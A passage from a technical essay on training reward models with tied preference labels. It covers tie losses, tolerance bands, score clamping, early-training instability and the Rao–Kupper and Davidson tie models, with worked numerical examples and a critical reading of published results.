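Real training takes much smaller steps, so B and C approach each other gradually and meet without overshooting. The strict pair keeps pulling B down with a strength of σ(−(A − B)). The kink is useful here because it lets the repaired term hold B and C exactly equal as long as λ is at least that strength, which is 0.27 when A leads B by 1. The two scores then fall together while A rises. A half label has no pull at a gap of zero, so B initially drops below C. At λ = 1, their gap would settle at about 0.55 if A's lead over B stayed at 1. In a neural network the scores share parameters and cannot move independently, so these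 figures describe only the direct pull of each label.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the code averages the loss. Xu and colleagues' formula averages the strict pairs and the ties separately, so λ sets the total weight of the ties. With 3,500 strict pairs and λ = 1, each tie counts seven times as much as a strict pair if there are 500 ties, and about 1.5 times as much if there are 2,300. If the code instead pools all the pairs and averages once, each tie counts λ times as much as a strict pair, and adding ties increases their total influence. A developer who reuses a published λ needs to know which averaging method it was used with.

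### Exact equality or a tolerance band

All the repaired losses are lowest when tied scores are exactly equal. That is too strict if a tie only means that the annotator couldn't see a difference.

Suppose annotators notice a difference in quality only when it exceeds 1, and three answers X, Y and Z have qualities of 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The annotators will call X and Y equal, call Y and Z equal, and prefer X to Z. Every label is correct, but if both tied pairs get equal scores, X cannot score higher than Z.

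When a model minimises the strict loss on X and Z plus a tie loss with λ = 1 on the other two pairs, half labels leave a gap of 1.51 between X and Z, and the squared gap leaves 0.40. The absolute gap and −log σ(−|Δ|) leave no gap, so the model loses the strict preference. A smooth tie loss has very little gradient at small gaps, so the strict loss can always separate X and Z somewhat. A tie loss with a kink at zero has a substantial gradient even at tiny gaps, which can cancel the gradient of the strict loss. In this example, that happens once λ reaches ½ for the absolute gap and 1 for −log σ(−|Δ|).

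A tolerance band avoids the conflict by leaving small gaps alone:

$$L_{\text{band}} = \max(0,\ |\Delta| - m)$$

The loss is zero while the tied scores are within *m* of each other. Beyond that, it pulls them together with a constant gradient of magnitude 1. With *m* = 0.5, X, Y and Z can score 1, 0.5 and 0. The loss is then zero for both ties, X with Y and Y with Z, and X stays ahead of Z by 1.

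The band also fits the labels in Multi-Type Preference Learning better than the squared gap does. A tie from Liu and colleagues' simulated teacher means only that the true difference is small, but their loss penalizes any nonzero gap. They did not test a band, so we don't know whether it would have improved their results.

Choosing *m* is difficult because the quality difference an annotator can notice isn't measured in the reward model's units. One way to choose it is to convert score gaps into win probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted win probability of 60%, so setting *m* = 0.41 accepts any tied pair whose predicted probability lies between 40% and 60%. A value of 0.2 narrows the range to about 45–55%. *m* may also need adjusting during training. Training on strict pairs keeps widening their gaps, and if all the scores spread out, a fixed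 band covers a shrinking part of their range.

A band is a poor choice when annotators have good reason to think that two responses are exactly equal, for example when they differ only in formatting that should not affect the score. The loss does not penalise small differences inside the band, so the reward model can consistently score one format slightly higher, and a language model trained against those scores could learn to exploit the difference.

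### Ties in learning to rank

Setting *m* = 0 turns the band into the absolute-gap loss, while making *m* very large removes the effect of ties on training. Much of the work on learning to rank, the field behind search engines, also leaves ties out. Researchers there have long faced ties, since many documents share the same relevance rating. Zhou, Xue and colleagues presented *Learning to rank with ties* at the SIGIR information-retrieval conference in 2008.

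Some ranking methods leave ties out by design. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) trains a model to pick out the highest-rated documents from those with lower ratings, then repeats this for the next rating down. The loss never compares documents with the same rating, so it is zero when every document has the same rating.

Others skip ties because they don't trust them. *A scale invariant ranking function for learning-to-rank* (2021) uses RankNet, a neural ranking method, as a baseline on search results in which the user booked one item. The paper's implementation compares the booked item with the others but never compares two unbooked items, on the grounds that the data contain no supervision for such pairs. This seems right, because a user who booked one hotel has not judged the others equally good.

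A tie can also stay in the dataset but contribute nothing to the gradient. The ranking loss in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (2019) is max(0, 1 − *l*Δ), where the label *l* is 1 or −1 for a strict pair and 0 for a tie. The loss for a tie is always 1, whatever the scores are, so its gradient is zero. The tie still counts in the average, which slightly dilutes the effect of the strict pairs. A developer who passes tie labels to an ordinary hinge loss may therefore wrongly believe that the model is learning from them.

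Ignoring ties does less harm in search than in reward modelling. A search engine only has to rank documents, and two equally relevant documents can appear in either order. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves as rewards, so if one of two equally good answers scores higher, the language model learns to produce more answers like that one.

*Which cycling environment appears safer?* (2024) trains a network on people's comparisons of street images, using a loss closer to Quark's. It adds a separate loss for ties, with its own weight λ₁, to a ranking loss for strict pairs. The tie loss brings the scores of tied images closer together, as the Quark term is supposed to. The paper reports that ties often added useful information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a different approach for cases such as ranking job candidates, in which ties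 have their own probability, controlled by a parameter θ = *e*^ε.

It is unclear who first applied a tolerance band to tied pairs, but the idea closely resembles two other losses. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2021) credits Joachims's 2002 work for the standard margin loss on strict pairs, which is zero once the scores differ in the right direction by at least a margin ν. The tolerance band reverses this condition, so the loss is zero when the scores differ by at most *m*. It also has the same shape as the ε-insensitive loss in support vector regression, which ignores prediction errors below a chosen size. Combining the band with the standard margin loss gives a literal margin-constrained loss, with a minimum gap for strict pairs and a maximum gap for ties. The Quark formula has neither limit, despite its name.

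### The reported gains

Xu and colleagues state that the combined loss improved accuracy in judging medical correctness by 1–2% and made the model much more robust near ambiguous boundaries. They give no table for the claim, and they don't specify whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the earlier accuracy. No figure compares the model's performance near the boundary with and without ties.

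The main text also leaves out the size of the test set and the variation between training runs, and both matter for a gain this small. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 pairs, so a gain of 1 point could easily be chance and a gain of 2 would be borderline. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points, and a gain of 2 points would be convincing, at least for that pair of training runs.

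Even a reliable gain wouldn't show which version of the loss produced it. Pseudo-labelling can improve a classifier, so the printed formula might also have raised accuracy, especially if many of the "same" pairs had a slightly better answer that the model could already detect. Measuring the average score gap on held-out ties before and after adding the term would show which sign was used, since the two versions should move the gap in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues also don't compare their loss with half labels. The gain may therefore come from using the ties at all, in which case a developer could get it with the standard cross-entropy loss.

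The more detailed results are for the helpfulness model. Xu and colleagues started from a training set that included 3,500 multi-turn preference pairs and added different numbers of ties. R1 and SGS are their names for two groups of test sets, and all figures are accuracies in percent:

| Ties added | R1 | SGS without multi-turn | Multi-turn dialogue | Earlier test sets | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
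| 0 | 62.76 | 68.04 | 76.65 | 71.15 | 71.15 |
| 500 | 64.55 | 66.81 | 79.64 | 73.04 | 71.85 |
| 1,000 | 62.15 | 67.50 | 74.56 | 70.89 | 70.52 |
| 2,300 | 61.82 | 68.85 | 75.12 | 70.22 | 71.52 |

Adding 500 ties raised multi-turn accuracy by 3 points, but with 1,000 or 2,300 ties it was lower than with none. The overall average rose, fell and then rose again as ties were added, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a moderate number of ties helps and more do harm. It moved just as erratically when the team added multi-turn preference pairs without ties, falling by 1.1 points between 500 and 1,000 pairs and rising by 1.5 between 1,000 and 2,000. Both changes are larger than the 0.7 points the average gained from 500 ties. The 3-point multi-turn gain stands out more, because the four training sets with multi-turn pairs but no ties all scored between 74.1 and 76.7. However, it is the best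 result from three tie settings, and nothing in the table indicates that runs were repeated.

Results on another task, generating medical precautions, are less favourable than Xu and colleagues suggest. Adding 826 ties to 1,456 balanced pairs gave the highest SGS score, 69.05%, which they highlight as evidence that mixing in ties generalises across medical tasks. That score was 0.7 points higher than with the same pairs alone, but accuracy on R1 fell by 2.1 points and the overall average fell from 71.91% to 70.18%. Adding 500 ties also raised the SGS score slightly and lowered the average by 0.9 points.

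## Early-training instability and the clamping of scores

Xu and colleagues combined the tie loss in their helpfulness model with Dynamic Distribution Clamping, which limits scores to a range that moves as the model learns. They added the clamp because scores fluctuated severely early in training. Such fluctuations can lead to exploding gradients, which produce updates so large that they undo what the network has learned. There is little evidence that ties caused the instability, even though the tie loss and the clamp were used together. A clamp can also do harm, because the model usually stops learning from a score beyond the limit.

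### Whether ties are the cause

Xu and colleagues treat three problems separately, using balanced sampling against length bias, the tie loss for ambiguous pairs, and the clamp against gradient instability. They attribute the instability to fluctuating reward distributions. In their experiments on the helpfulness model, they vary the numbers of strict pairs and ties but not the clamp, and they report final accuracies rather than gradients, so we can't tell from the results what made training stable or unstable.

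Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tracked DPO training for Chinese–English translation with and without tied pairs. With clear pairs alone, the reward gaps grew steadily and training settled after about 500 batches. When tied pairs made up half of the data, the gaps on clear pairs grew much less and the gaps on tied pairs hardly grew. The loss fell on clear pairs and rose on tied ones, and the gradients stayed large. The ties kept training from settling but did not make it diverge. They also narrowed the range of the scores. At β = 0.1, the gaps on unseen tied pairs had a standard deviation of 4.8 after training with ties, compared with 13.2 after training on clear pairs alone.

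This experiment treated tied pairs as strict pairs, so it provides little evidence about half labels or a separate tie loss. Its result also may not apply to early reward-model training. DPO normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so every gap is exactly zero at the first step, whereas a reward model with a new, randomly initialised scoring layer can start with widely spread scores.

*RENEW* did use half labels, but it reports only the error at the end of training. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, including ties changed the baseline's mean error from 0.115 to 0.086 and RENEW's own from 0.078 to 0.085, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.02. A collapse would probably have raised the final error far more, but a brief disturbance early in training could have had no effect on it.

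In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state that pairs of similar quality can destabilise DPO. They divided a preference dataset into three levels of difficulty and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The hardest pairs gave slower learning, lower accuracy and smaller reward gaps, which is a sign of weak learning rather than divergence. The instability Pang and colleagues describe is mainly likelihood displacement, in which the language model's probabilities for both the winner and the loser fall. A reward model doesn't have this problem, since its loss depends only on the difference between two scores.

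A developer could test this directly with little compute by training several reward models on the same strict pairs. The runs would differ in whether ties are left out, labelled 0.5 or trained with a squared penalty, and the developer would record the size of the gradients and the spread of the scores over the first few hundred steps.

### How ties could disturb the first steps

Without such a test, the loss functions themselves show what could go wrong.

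Coin-flip labels add noise when the model has learned very little. Suppose a batch has 32 strict pairs and 32 ties, all with a score gap of zero. Exactly one response in each pair has some useful property, and that response wins 60% of the strict pairs. Each strict pair pushes the property's effect on the score up or down by ½, so the expected total is 3.2 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Coin flips on the ties add nothing to the expected total but raise the standard deviation to 4.0, so more batches push the effect in the wrong direction. Half labels on the ties would add neither signal nor noise here.

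If the loss on tied pairs is the squared score gap, the risk of instability depends on how widely the starting scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient magnitude on a tied pair is about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 23, but the weight of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues mostly used reduces it to 1.1. Setting the new scoring layer's weights to zero also prevents large initial gradients on tied pairs, because all responses then start with the same score.

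An absolute-gap loss makes tied scores overshoot each other when their gap is near zero, as it may be for many pairs at the start of training. If each step moves each score 0.1 toward the other, a gap of 0.05 becomes −0.15, then 0.05 again, and so on. A low initial learning rate keeps these oscillations small.

A heavy tie weight stalls training rather than making the scores diverge. In the earlier example with half of the labels tied, raising the half-label weight from 1 to 10 shrinks the score gap from 1.10 to 0.18. The loss stays near 0.69, so the loss curve looks like that of a model that has not started learning. Some flattening of the scores may be useful. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for video generation, argues that tied pairs limit isolated score spikes that a generator would otherwise learn to exploit.

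Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of their helpfulness model with 1,000 ties to a similar effect, the dilution of preference gradients. That explanation works only if the code averages all pairs together, but the formula for their correctness model averages ties and strict pairs separately. They also recommend a ratio of 3:1 to 4:1 for what they call pairwise and pointwise signals. If this means strict pairs to ties, the advice is odd, because their best result used 3,500 multi-turn pairs and 500 ties, a ratio of 7:1, and the less accurate run with 1,000 ties had a ratio of 3.5:1.

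### Where an explosion can come from

The Bradley–Terry loss can't produce an explosion through the score gap alone, because its gradient with respect to Δ never exceeds 1 in size. What changes the network is the gradient with respect to its parameters θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}\left(\frac{\partial r_1}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial r_2}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

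That limit applies only to the first factor. The second factor, which measures how much the two scores change when the parameters change, has no limit. It can be large if the scoring layer has large random weights or the network's internal values are large. A high learning rate then turns a large gradient into a damaging step, whether or not the pair is a tie.

Numerical errors can also break training. If a program computes σ(Δ) as 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)) and then takes the logarithm, the loss is infinite whenever σ(Δ) rounds to zero. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, a strict pair with a gap of −12 is enough to cause this, because *e*¹² is about 163,000 and the largest number the format can represent is 65,504. Standard library functions for log σ avoid this problem.

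The tie term that Xu and colleagues printed for their correctness model also has a bounded gradient, so it would not explode. But if the helpfulness model used the same term with the wrong sign, its ties could have contributed to the early fluctuations by pushing tied scores apart, which a correct tie loss would not do.

Gradient clipping is the most direct protection against exploding gradients. When the length of an update exceeds a limit, clipping shrinks the whole update, keeping its direction and without changing the scores. Xu and colleagues compare their method with fixed clipping thresholds in principle but give no figures for either.

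### Dynamic Distribution Clamping

Xu and colleagues describe the clamp in a few sentences. The most natural reading is this:

1. Score a set of validation responses with the current reward model.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation *s* of those scores.
3. Set the limits, for example at μ − 2*s* and μ + 2*s*.
4. Move any training score outside the limits to the nearer one, and compute the loss from the results.
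5. Recompute the limits as training continues.

In symbols, the loss uses

$$\tilde r = \min\bigl(\max(r,\ \mu-2s),\ \mu+2s\bigr)$$

in place of *r*. Xu and colleagues don't specify how often they recompute the limits or whether gradients pass through the clamp. They claim that it suppresses extreme outliers while keeping the informative tails of the distribution, and that it thereby prevents vanishing gradients and "training collapse".

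The source of μ and *s* matters because an outlier can widen limits computed from its own batch enough to escape clamping. Suppose a batch has the scores −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 40. The mean is 8.1 and the standard deviation is 15.96, so limits two standard deviations from the mean are −23.8 and 40.03, and the score of 40 is left unchanged. A score of 40 million would also escape, because no value in a group of *n* can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean, which is exactly 2 for five scores. In a batch of 64 with one score of 40 and the others near zero, the upper limit would be about 10.5, so the 40 would be clamped.

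Computing the limits from validation scores avoids this if those scores contain no such outlier. If they have the same mean and standard deviation as the four ordinary scores, 0.125 and 0.74, the limits are −1.35 and 1.60, and the clamp lowers the score of 40 to 1.60.

Clamping removes the extreme value from the loss, but the network still gives that response a score of 40. The table covers two cases: the response with a score of 1 is the true winner against the one with 40, or the two are tied. Each cell gives the size of the gradient on the score of 1, then on the score of 40. The calculations treat the limits as constants and use the ordinary clamp function, whose gradient is zero outside the limits.

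| Limit | Scores in the loss | Strict pair, 1 beats 40 | Tie with squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 40 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 78 and 78 |
| Two batch standard deviations | 1 and 40 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 78 and 78 |
| Fixed, from −5 to 5 | 1 and 5 | 0.98 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Two validation standard deviations | 1 and 1.60 | 0.65 and 0 | 1.2 and 0 |

The clamp helps with the squared gap, where it reduces a gradient of 78 to 1.2. But whenever it acts, the outlier, the score that most needs correcting, receives no gradient from that pair. It can come down only indirectly, when training on other pairs changes shared parameters.

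A clamp can also turn a strict pair into a false tie. With fixed limits of −5 and 5, two responses that score 6 and 9 both enter the loss as 5. The gap becomes zero, the loss is 0.69, and neither score receives a gradient, whichever response the annotator preferred. Because the loss depends only on score gaps, the model may give every answer to one prompt a high score. Clamping individual scores could then remove the gradient from every comparison on that prompt, even if the gaps are modest. Clamping the gap instead would avoid this.

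So the claim about vanishing gradients can hold only in comparison with fixed limits. If the scores drift from around 0 to around 20, fixed limits of −5 and 5 cut off almost all gradients, while limits that follow the distribution leave most of them intact. But even these limits would keep cutting off some gradients after training had become stable, because about one score in 22 in a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from the mean.

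Limits that follow the score distribution can also fluctuate with it. For this reason, Xu and colleagues do not use live statistics in the later reinforcement-learning stage, where the mean and variance of the rewards change drastically early on. They compute both once, before reinforcement learning starts, and clip the standardised rewards at, for example, five standard deviations. Clipping does less harm at that stage because the reward model no longer learns from the scores. Frozen statistics would not suit reward-model training, because the initial scores have no meaningful scale, but a running average of μ and *s* would steady the limits.

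### Clamped probabilities and smoother limits

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, clamp the predicted probability of a win instead of the scores. For a strict pair, they clamp σ(Δ) to between 0.4 and 0.6 and use its negative logarithm as the loss. Since σ(0.405) ≈ 0.6, this is equivalent to clamping the score gap Δ to between −0.405 and 0.405, so it never creates a false tie between two high scores.

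With a literal clamp, though, a pair trains the model only while its gap lies inside that narrow range. Once the winner leads by 0.405, the pair has no gradient, which stops the scores from spreading. The same happens when the loser leads by more than 0.405. At a gap of −0.8, the ordinary loss has a gradient of −0.69 and the clamped loss has none. The same clamp on a half label would ignore every tied pair with a wide gap, and those are the pairs whose scores need the most correction.

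Fang and colleagues give the opposite rationale, arguing that extreme probabilities make the gradient vanish and that the clamp keeps training in a range where it doesn't. But a hard clamp can't restore a vanished gradient, because it sets the gradient to exactly zero outside its limits. Their code may pass gradients through the clamp as if it were absent, which would change this analysis. They report that clamping improved the coherence of the resulting language model's text by 15%. If the clamp did block gradients, it probably helped by stopping training from widening score gaps that were already correct.

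Softer targets have that benefit without the dead zones. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which trains reward models for music, uses label smoothing with a ratio of 0.2 to counter over-confidence from noisy machine-made labels. Under the usual convention, the target for a strict pair becomes 0.9 instead of 1, and the gradient is σ(Δ) − 0.9. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.20, and a pair with a gap of −4 still gets a gradient of −0.88. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes a reward model with much milder smoothing. Its most reliable strict pairs have a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9.

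Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, add a penalty that grows as the gap approaches a cap *c*:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(c-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta-c) - \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The two parts balance when the gap is half the cap. With *c* = 10, training widens a gap of 2, leaves a gap of 5 unchanged and narrows a gap of 8. If the losing response scores 39 higher, as in the example above, the gradient still has a magnitude of almost 1 and acts on both scores.

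Zhou and colleagues give similar responses a lower cap, measuring similarity by relative length or by comparing the texts' numerical representations. These caps raised accuracy slightly, while random or fixed caps gave results close to or somewhat below those of the ordinary loss. In the dialogue task, the language model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 2.48% higher than with ordinary RLHF. Relying on similarity is risky in medicine, however, because two answers that differ only in a drug's dose look almost identical, and one could be dangerous.

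### Limiting a margin that moves

Clipping is safer when it limits a target instead of a score. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train with DPO and require the gap on a strongly preferred pair to exceed the model's current gap on a weaker pair. They found that the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. The gradient with respect to each gap is still at most 1, but the required gap keeps changing because a pair can be the stronger one in one comparison and the weaker one in another. Widening its gap to meet the requirement in the first comparison raises the requirement in the second.

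They clip the required margin to between 0 and 10, so a pair whose gap has reached 20 gets almost no further push, even if the weaker pair's gap is also 20. The lower limit applies when the model ranks the weaker pair in the wrong order. They also compute the margin from a slowly updated copy of the model. Each update sets the copy's parameters to a weighted average of 99% their old values and 1% those of the model in training. After a sudden change in the model, the copy takes about 69 updates to move halfway to the new parameters.

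Neither change blocks learning, because Chittepu and colleagues already send no gradient through the margin. Their main experiments use both changes together, so we don't know how much each contributes. The slow copy could also supply the limits for Dynamic Distribution Clamping, instead of running averages.

### Introducing ties later

If ties disturb only the first training steps, a developer could leave them out at the start. Several projects train in a similar order for other reasons. *Command A* describes one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, followed by a second stage with about 350,000 better ones, including reliable tied pairs with a half label. The team chose two stages because performance collapsed when the reward model saw the same data a second time. This collapse came late in training, and the team blamed memorisation, not ties.

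*CMI-RewardBench* trains first on machine-labelled pairs without ties, then fine-tunes on human annotations. Xu and colleagues trained their correctness model on synthetic data, then on expert labels. The experts supplied the "same" labels, so ties may also have entered that model's training only in the later stage.

Other work changes the order of strict pairs. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) trains a reward model first on deliberately contrasting responses, then on intermediate pairs, and finally on randomly sampled pairs, which are often harder to tell apart. Pang and colleagues found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, with pairs ordered from easy to difficult than with pairs in random order. Results improved further when, for the difficult pairs, they replaced DPO with training the model to imitate the preferred response. Reward models can't be trained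 to imitate responses because they don't generate text.

None of these projects compares introducing ties later in training with using the same ties from the start, and there seems to be no published test of gradually increasing the tie weight. The results on near-ties make a late start plausible, but a near-tie label still favors one response, whereas a tie loss trains the model to score both equally.

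Delaying the ties could even make matters worse with the squared gap, because training on strict pairs alone spreads the scores, so tied pairs would already have wide gaps when they were introduced. In the translation experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model trained only on clear pairs gave unseen tied pairs gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2. If those gaps were roughly normal, a squared penalty introduced at that point would start with an average gradient of about 21 per tied pair before weighting, compared with at most ½ for half labels.

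A gradual increase from the first step avoids that shock. The weight at step *t* could be

$$\lambda_t = \lambda \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where *T* is the length of the increase. With λ = 0.05 and *T* = 1,000, the weight is 0.005 at step 100 and reaches its full value at step 1,000. The strict pairs then have time to establish which responses are better, while the ties already restrain the gaps that would otherwise grow. Half labels with a moderate weight probably don't need such a schedule.

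## Preference models with a third outcome for ties

The tie losses described so far are added to a model that gives ties no probability, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give them. Statisticians addressed the same problem by treating a tie as a third outcome, alongside a win and a loss. Training then maximises the probability of the outcome the annotator reported, and one parameter controls how common ties are. Researchers have used two such models in preference training, Rao and Kupper's from 1967 and Davidson's from 1970.

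### The Rao–Kupper model

The model handicaps each response in turn by multiplying its opponent's strength by a number θ ≥ 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\theta e^{r_2}} = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(2 \succ 1) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta)$$

The two wins no longer add up to one, and the remainder is the probability of a tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\Delta+\log\theta) - \sigma(\Delta-\log\theta) = (\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\log\theta)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\log\theta)$$

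These formulas describe a logistic model with two thresholds. Suppose an annotator perceives the true gap Δ plus a random error with a logistic distribution. The annotator names the first response if the perceived gap is above log θ, names the second if it is below −log θ, and otherwise declares a tie. When θ = 1, both thresholds become zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Adding more thresholds gives a model for graded labels such as "slightly better".

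The probability of a tie is highest when two responses are equally good, where it equals (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). This is one half for θ = 3 and two thirds for θ = 5. The probability falls equally as the gap between the responses widens in either direction, and far from zero it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra point of gap.

### The Davidson model

Davidson wanted ties without disturbing the odds between winning and losing. In the account that Chen and colleagues give, he started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of the two win probabilities to equal the ratio of the strengths, e^Δ. The Rao–Kupper model violates this. With θ = 5 and a gap of 1, a win is 5.1 times as likely as a loss, when the strengths differ by a factor of 2.7. Davidson kept the ratio at e^Δ and made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

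$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

Here ν ≥ 0 controls the frequency of ties, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With θ = 3 and ν = 1, equal responses tie half of the time in both models, but the probabilities separate as the gap grows:

| Gap Δ | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
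|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948, 0.046, 0.006 | 0.776, 0.210, 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.001 | 0.907, 0.090, 0.002 |

At ν = 1, the Davidson formulas simplify to

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\Delta/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\Delta/2)$$

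At ν = 1, the Davidson model gives the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry votes at half the score gap Δ, with a tie when the votes split. The loss on a strict pair is then −2 log σ(Δ/2), and the loss on a tie is twice the half-label loss at Δ/2, minus a constant. Training with this model is therefore the same as using ordinary cross-entropy with half labels for ties, except that the scores are spread twice as widely and the loss is doubled. In DPO, it amounts to using half labels and halving β.

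### The pull on a tied pair

With P₁ and P₂ for the two win probabilities, the gradients of the tie losses with respect to Δ are

$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } P_1 - P_2, \qquad \text{Davidson: } \tfrac12(P_1 - P_2)$$

The half-label gradient, σ(Δ) − ½, is also half the difference between the two win probabilities, computed with the Bradley–Terry model. All of these gradients are zero when the scores are equal. Elsewhere they differ in strength:

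| Loss on a tied pair | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half label | 0.122 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.062 | 0.231 | 0.493 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.186 | 0.668 | 1.000 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 10 | 0.084 | 0.412 | 1.000 |

As θ approaches 1, the Rao–Kupper gradient for a tie approaches twice the half-label gradient. As θ grows, the gradient weakens at small gaps and stays close to 1 at large ones. The tie loss then resembles a smooth version of the tolerance band from the discussion of margin-constrained losses, with *m* = log θ. A strict pair has the loss −log σ(Δ − log θ), so log θ is also the margin by which the winner should lead. The Rao–Kupper model therefore gives a smooth margin-constrained loss that uses the same threshold for strict pairs and ties.

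This helps with the three answers X, Y and Z, where the annotators rated X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but preferred X to Z. With θ = 3, the Rao–Kupper loss gives X a reward 1.80 higher than Z's, compared with 1.51 higher for half labels.

### What a forced choice does to the learned gap

If ties follow the Rao–Kupper model but annotators have no tie button, the learned gaps may be wrong. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* works out the error under the assumption that annotators choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. Half of the ties then become wins for the first response, so the recorded win rate is P₁ + ½P(tie). A Bradley–Terry model fits best when its predicted probability equals that rate. Writing $\hat\Delta$ for the learned gap,

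$$\sigma(\hat\Delta) = P_1 + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie}), \qquad \sigma(-\hat\Delta) = P_2 + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$$

Subtracting these equations removes the tie term, and solving for the learned gap gives

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

When the gap Δ is positive, the logarithm is negative, so the Bradley–Terry model understates the preference. As Δ grows, the fraction approaches 2θ/(1 + θ²), so the size of the error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)).

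With θ = 5 and a true gap of 1, the better response wins with probability 0.352, ties with probability 0.579 and loses with probability 0.069. Breaking ties by coin flip raises its win rate to 0.642, which corresponds to a learned gap of 0.58. For this θ, the learned gap can differ from the true gap by at most 0.96.

Discarding the ties produces the opposite error. The remaining strict pairs have odds of P₁ to P₂, so a Bradley–Terry fit learns a gap of log(P₁/P₂):

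| True gap (θ = 5) | Learned gap, ties decided by coin flip | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 5.53 |

Half labels have the same bias as coin flips because their average gradient is the same. If ties instead follow the Davidson model, discarding them causes no bias, since the ratio of wins to losses is still e^Δ. Coin flips are then more harmful, because at ν = 1 they halve every gap and the error has no upper limit. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on a model of ties that developers rarely check.

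None of these errors changes which response should score higher, so a reward model with enough data would still rank the pair correctly. Rescaling the rewards would undo a uniform shrinkage, but Rao–Kupper shrinkage depends on the size of the gap. With θ = 5, it removes about 44% of a very small gap and 23% of a gap of 4.

The theorem also treats each pair separately, while a reward model gives each response one score. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1. The theorem predicts learned gaps of 0.58 for each of these pairs and 1.30 for A against C, but the two smaller gaps add up to only 1.17. No set of scores satisfies all three predictions, so the fitted model must miss at least one. The result is exact only when the data create no such conflict, as with two responses per prompt.

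### Are forced choices coin flips?

The bias disappears if annotators who cannot declare a tie go by the slight difference they perceive. In the threshold model, they would pick the first response whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which happens with probability σ(Δ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, so the learned gap would be correct. In the example with a true gap of 1, the forced choices need to favour the better response only 65% of the time. Even at 60%, the learned gap is 0.85 instead of 0.58.

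HelpSteer2-Preference suggests that such choices carry information, since its annotators often agreed on a winner between responses they had rated equally helpful. But equal ratings are not declared ties, and some of that agreement could come from the annotators' tendency to favor the second response.

Chen and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They trained a model with DPO on near-equal pairs of summaries, then swapped the winner and loser in every pair and trained again. The model's summaries beat human-written ones 58.6% of the time with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones. The difference is six summaries out of 256, well within chance, so the original labels seem to have contributed nothing useful. But these pairs counted as near-equal because a DPO model gave both summaries similar scores, and a person might still have seen a difference in many of them.

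The examples in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* illustrate the difficulty of identifying ties from reward models' scores. They come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of forced choices, and the reward gap between the two responses in each pair, averaged over ten reward models, is near zero. In one pair, both responses ask someone who wants to start running what kind of running or programme they have in mind, and a tie is plausible. In another, one response lists themes of *Oliver Twist* and the other offers a vague paragraph about poverty. The average gap is 0.0, but many readers would prefer the list.

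A direct way to test the coin-flip assumption would be to let annotators mark a tie, then ask those who did to choose a response anyway. If several annotators did this for the same pairs, their forced choices would agree about half of the time if they were random, and more often if the annotators perceived a difference.

### Correcting forced-choice data

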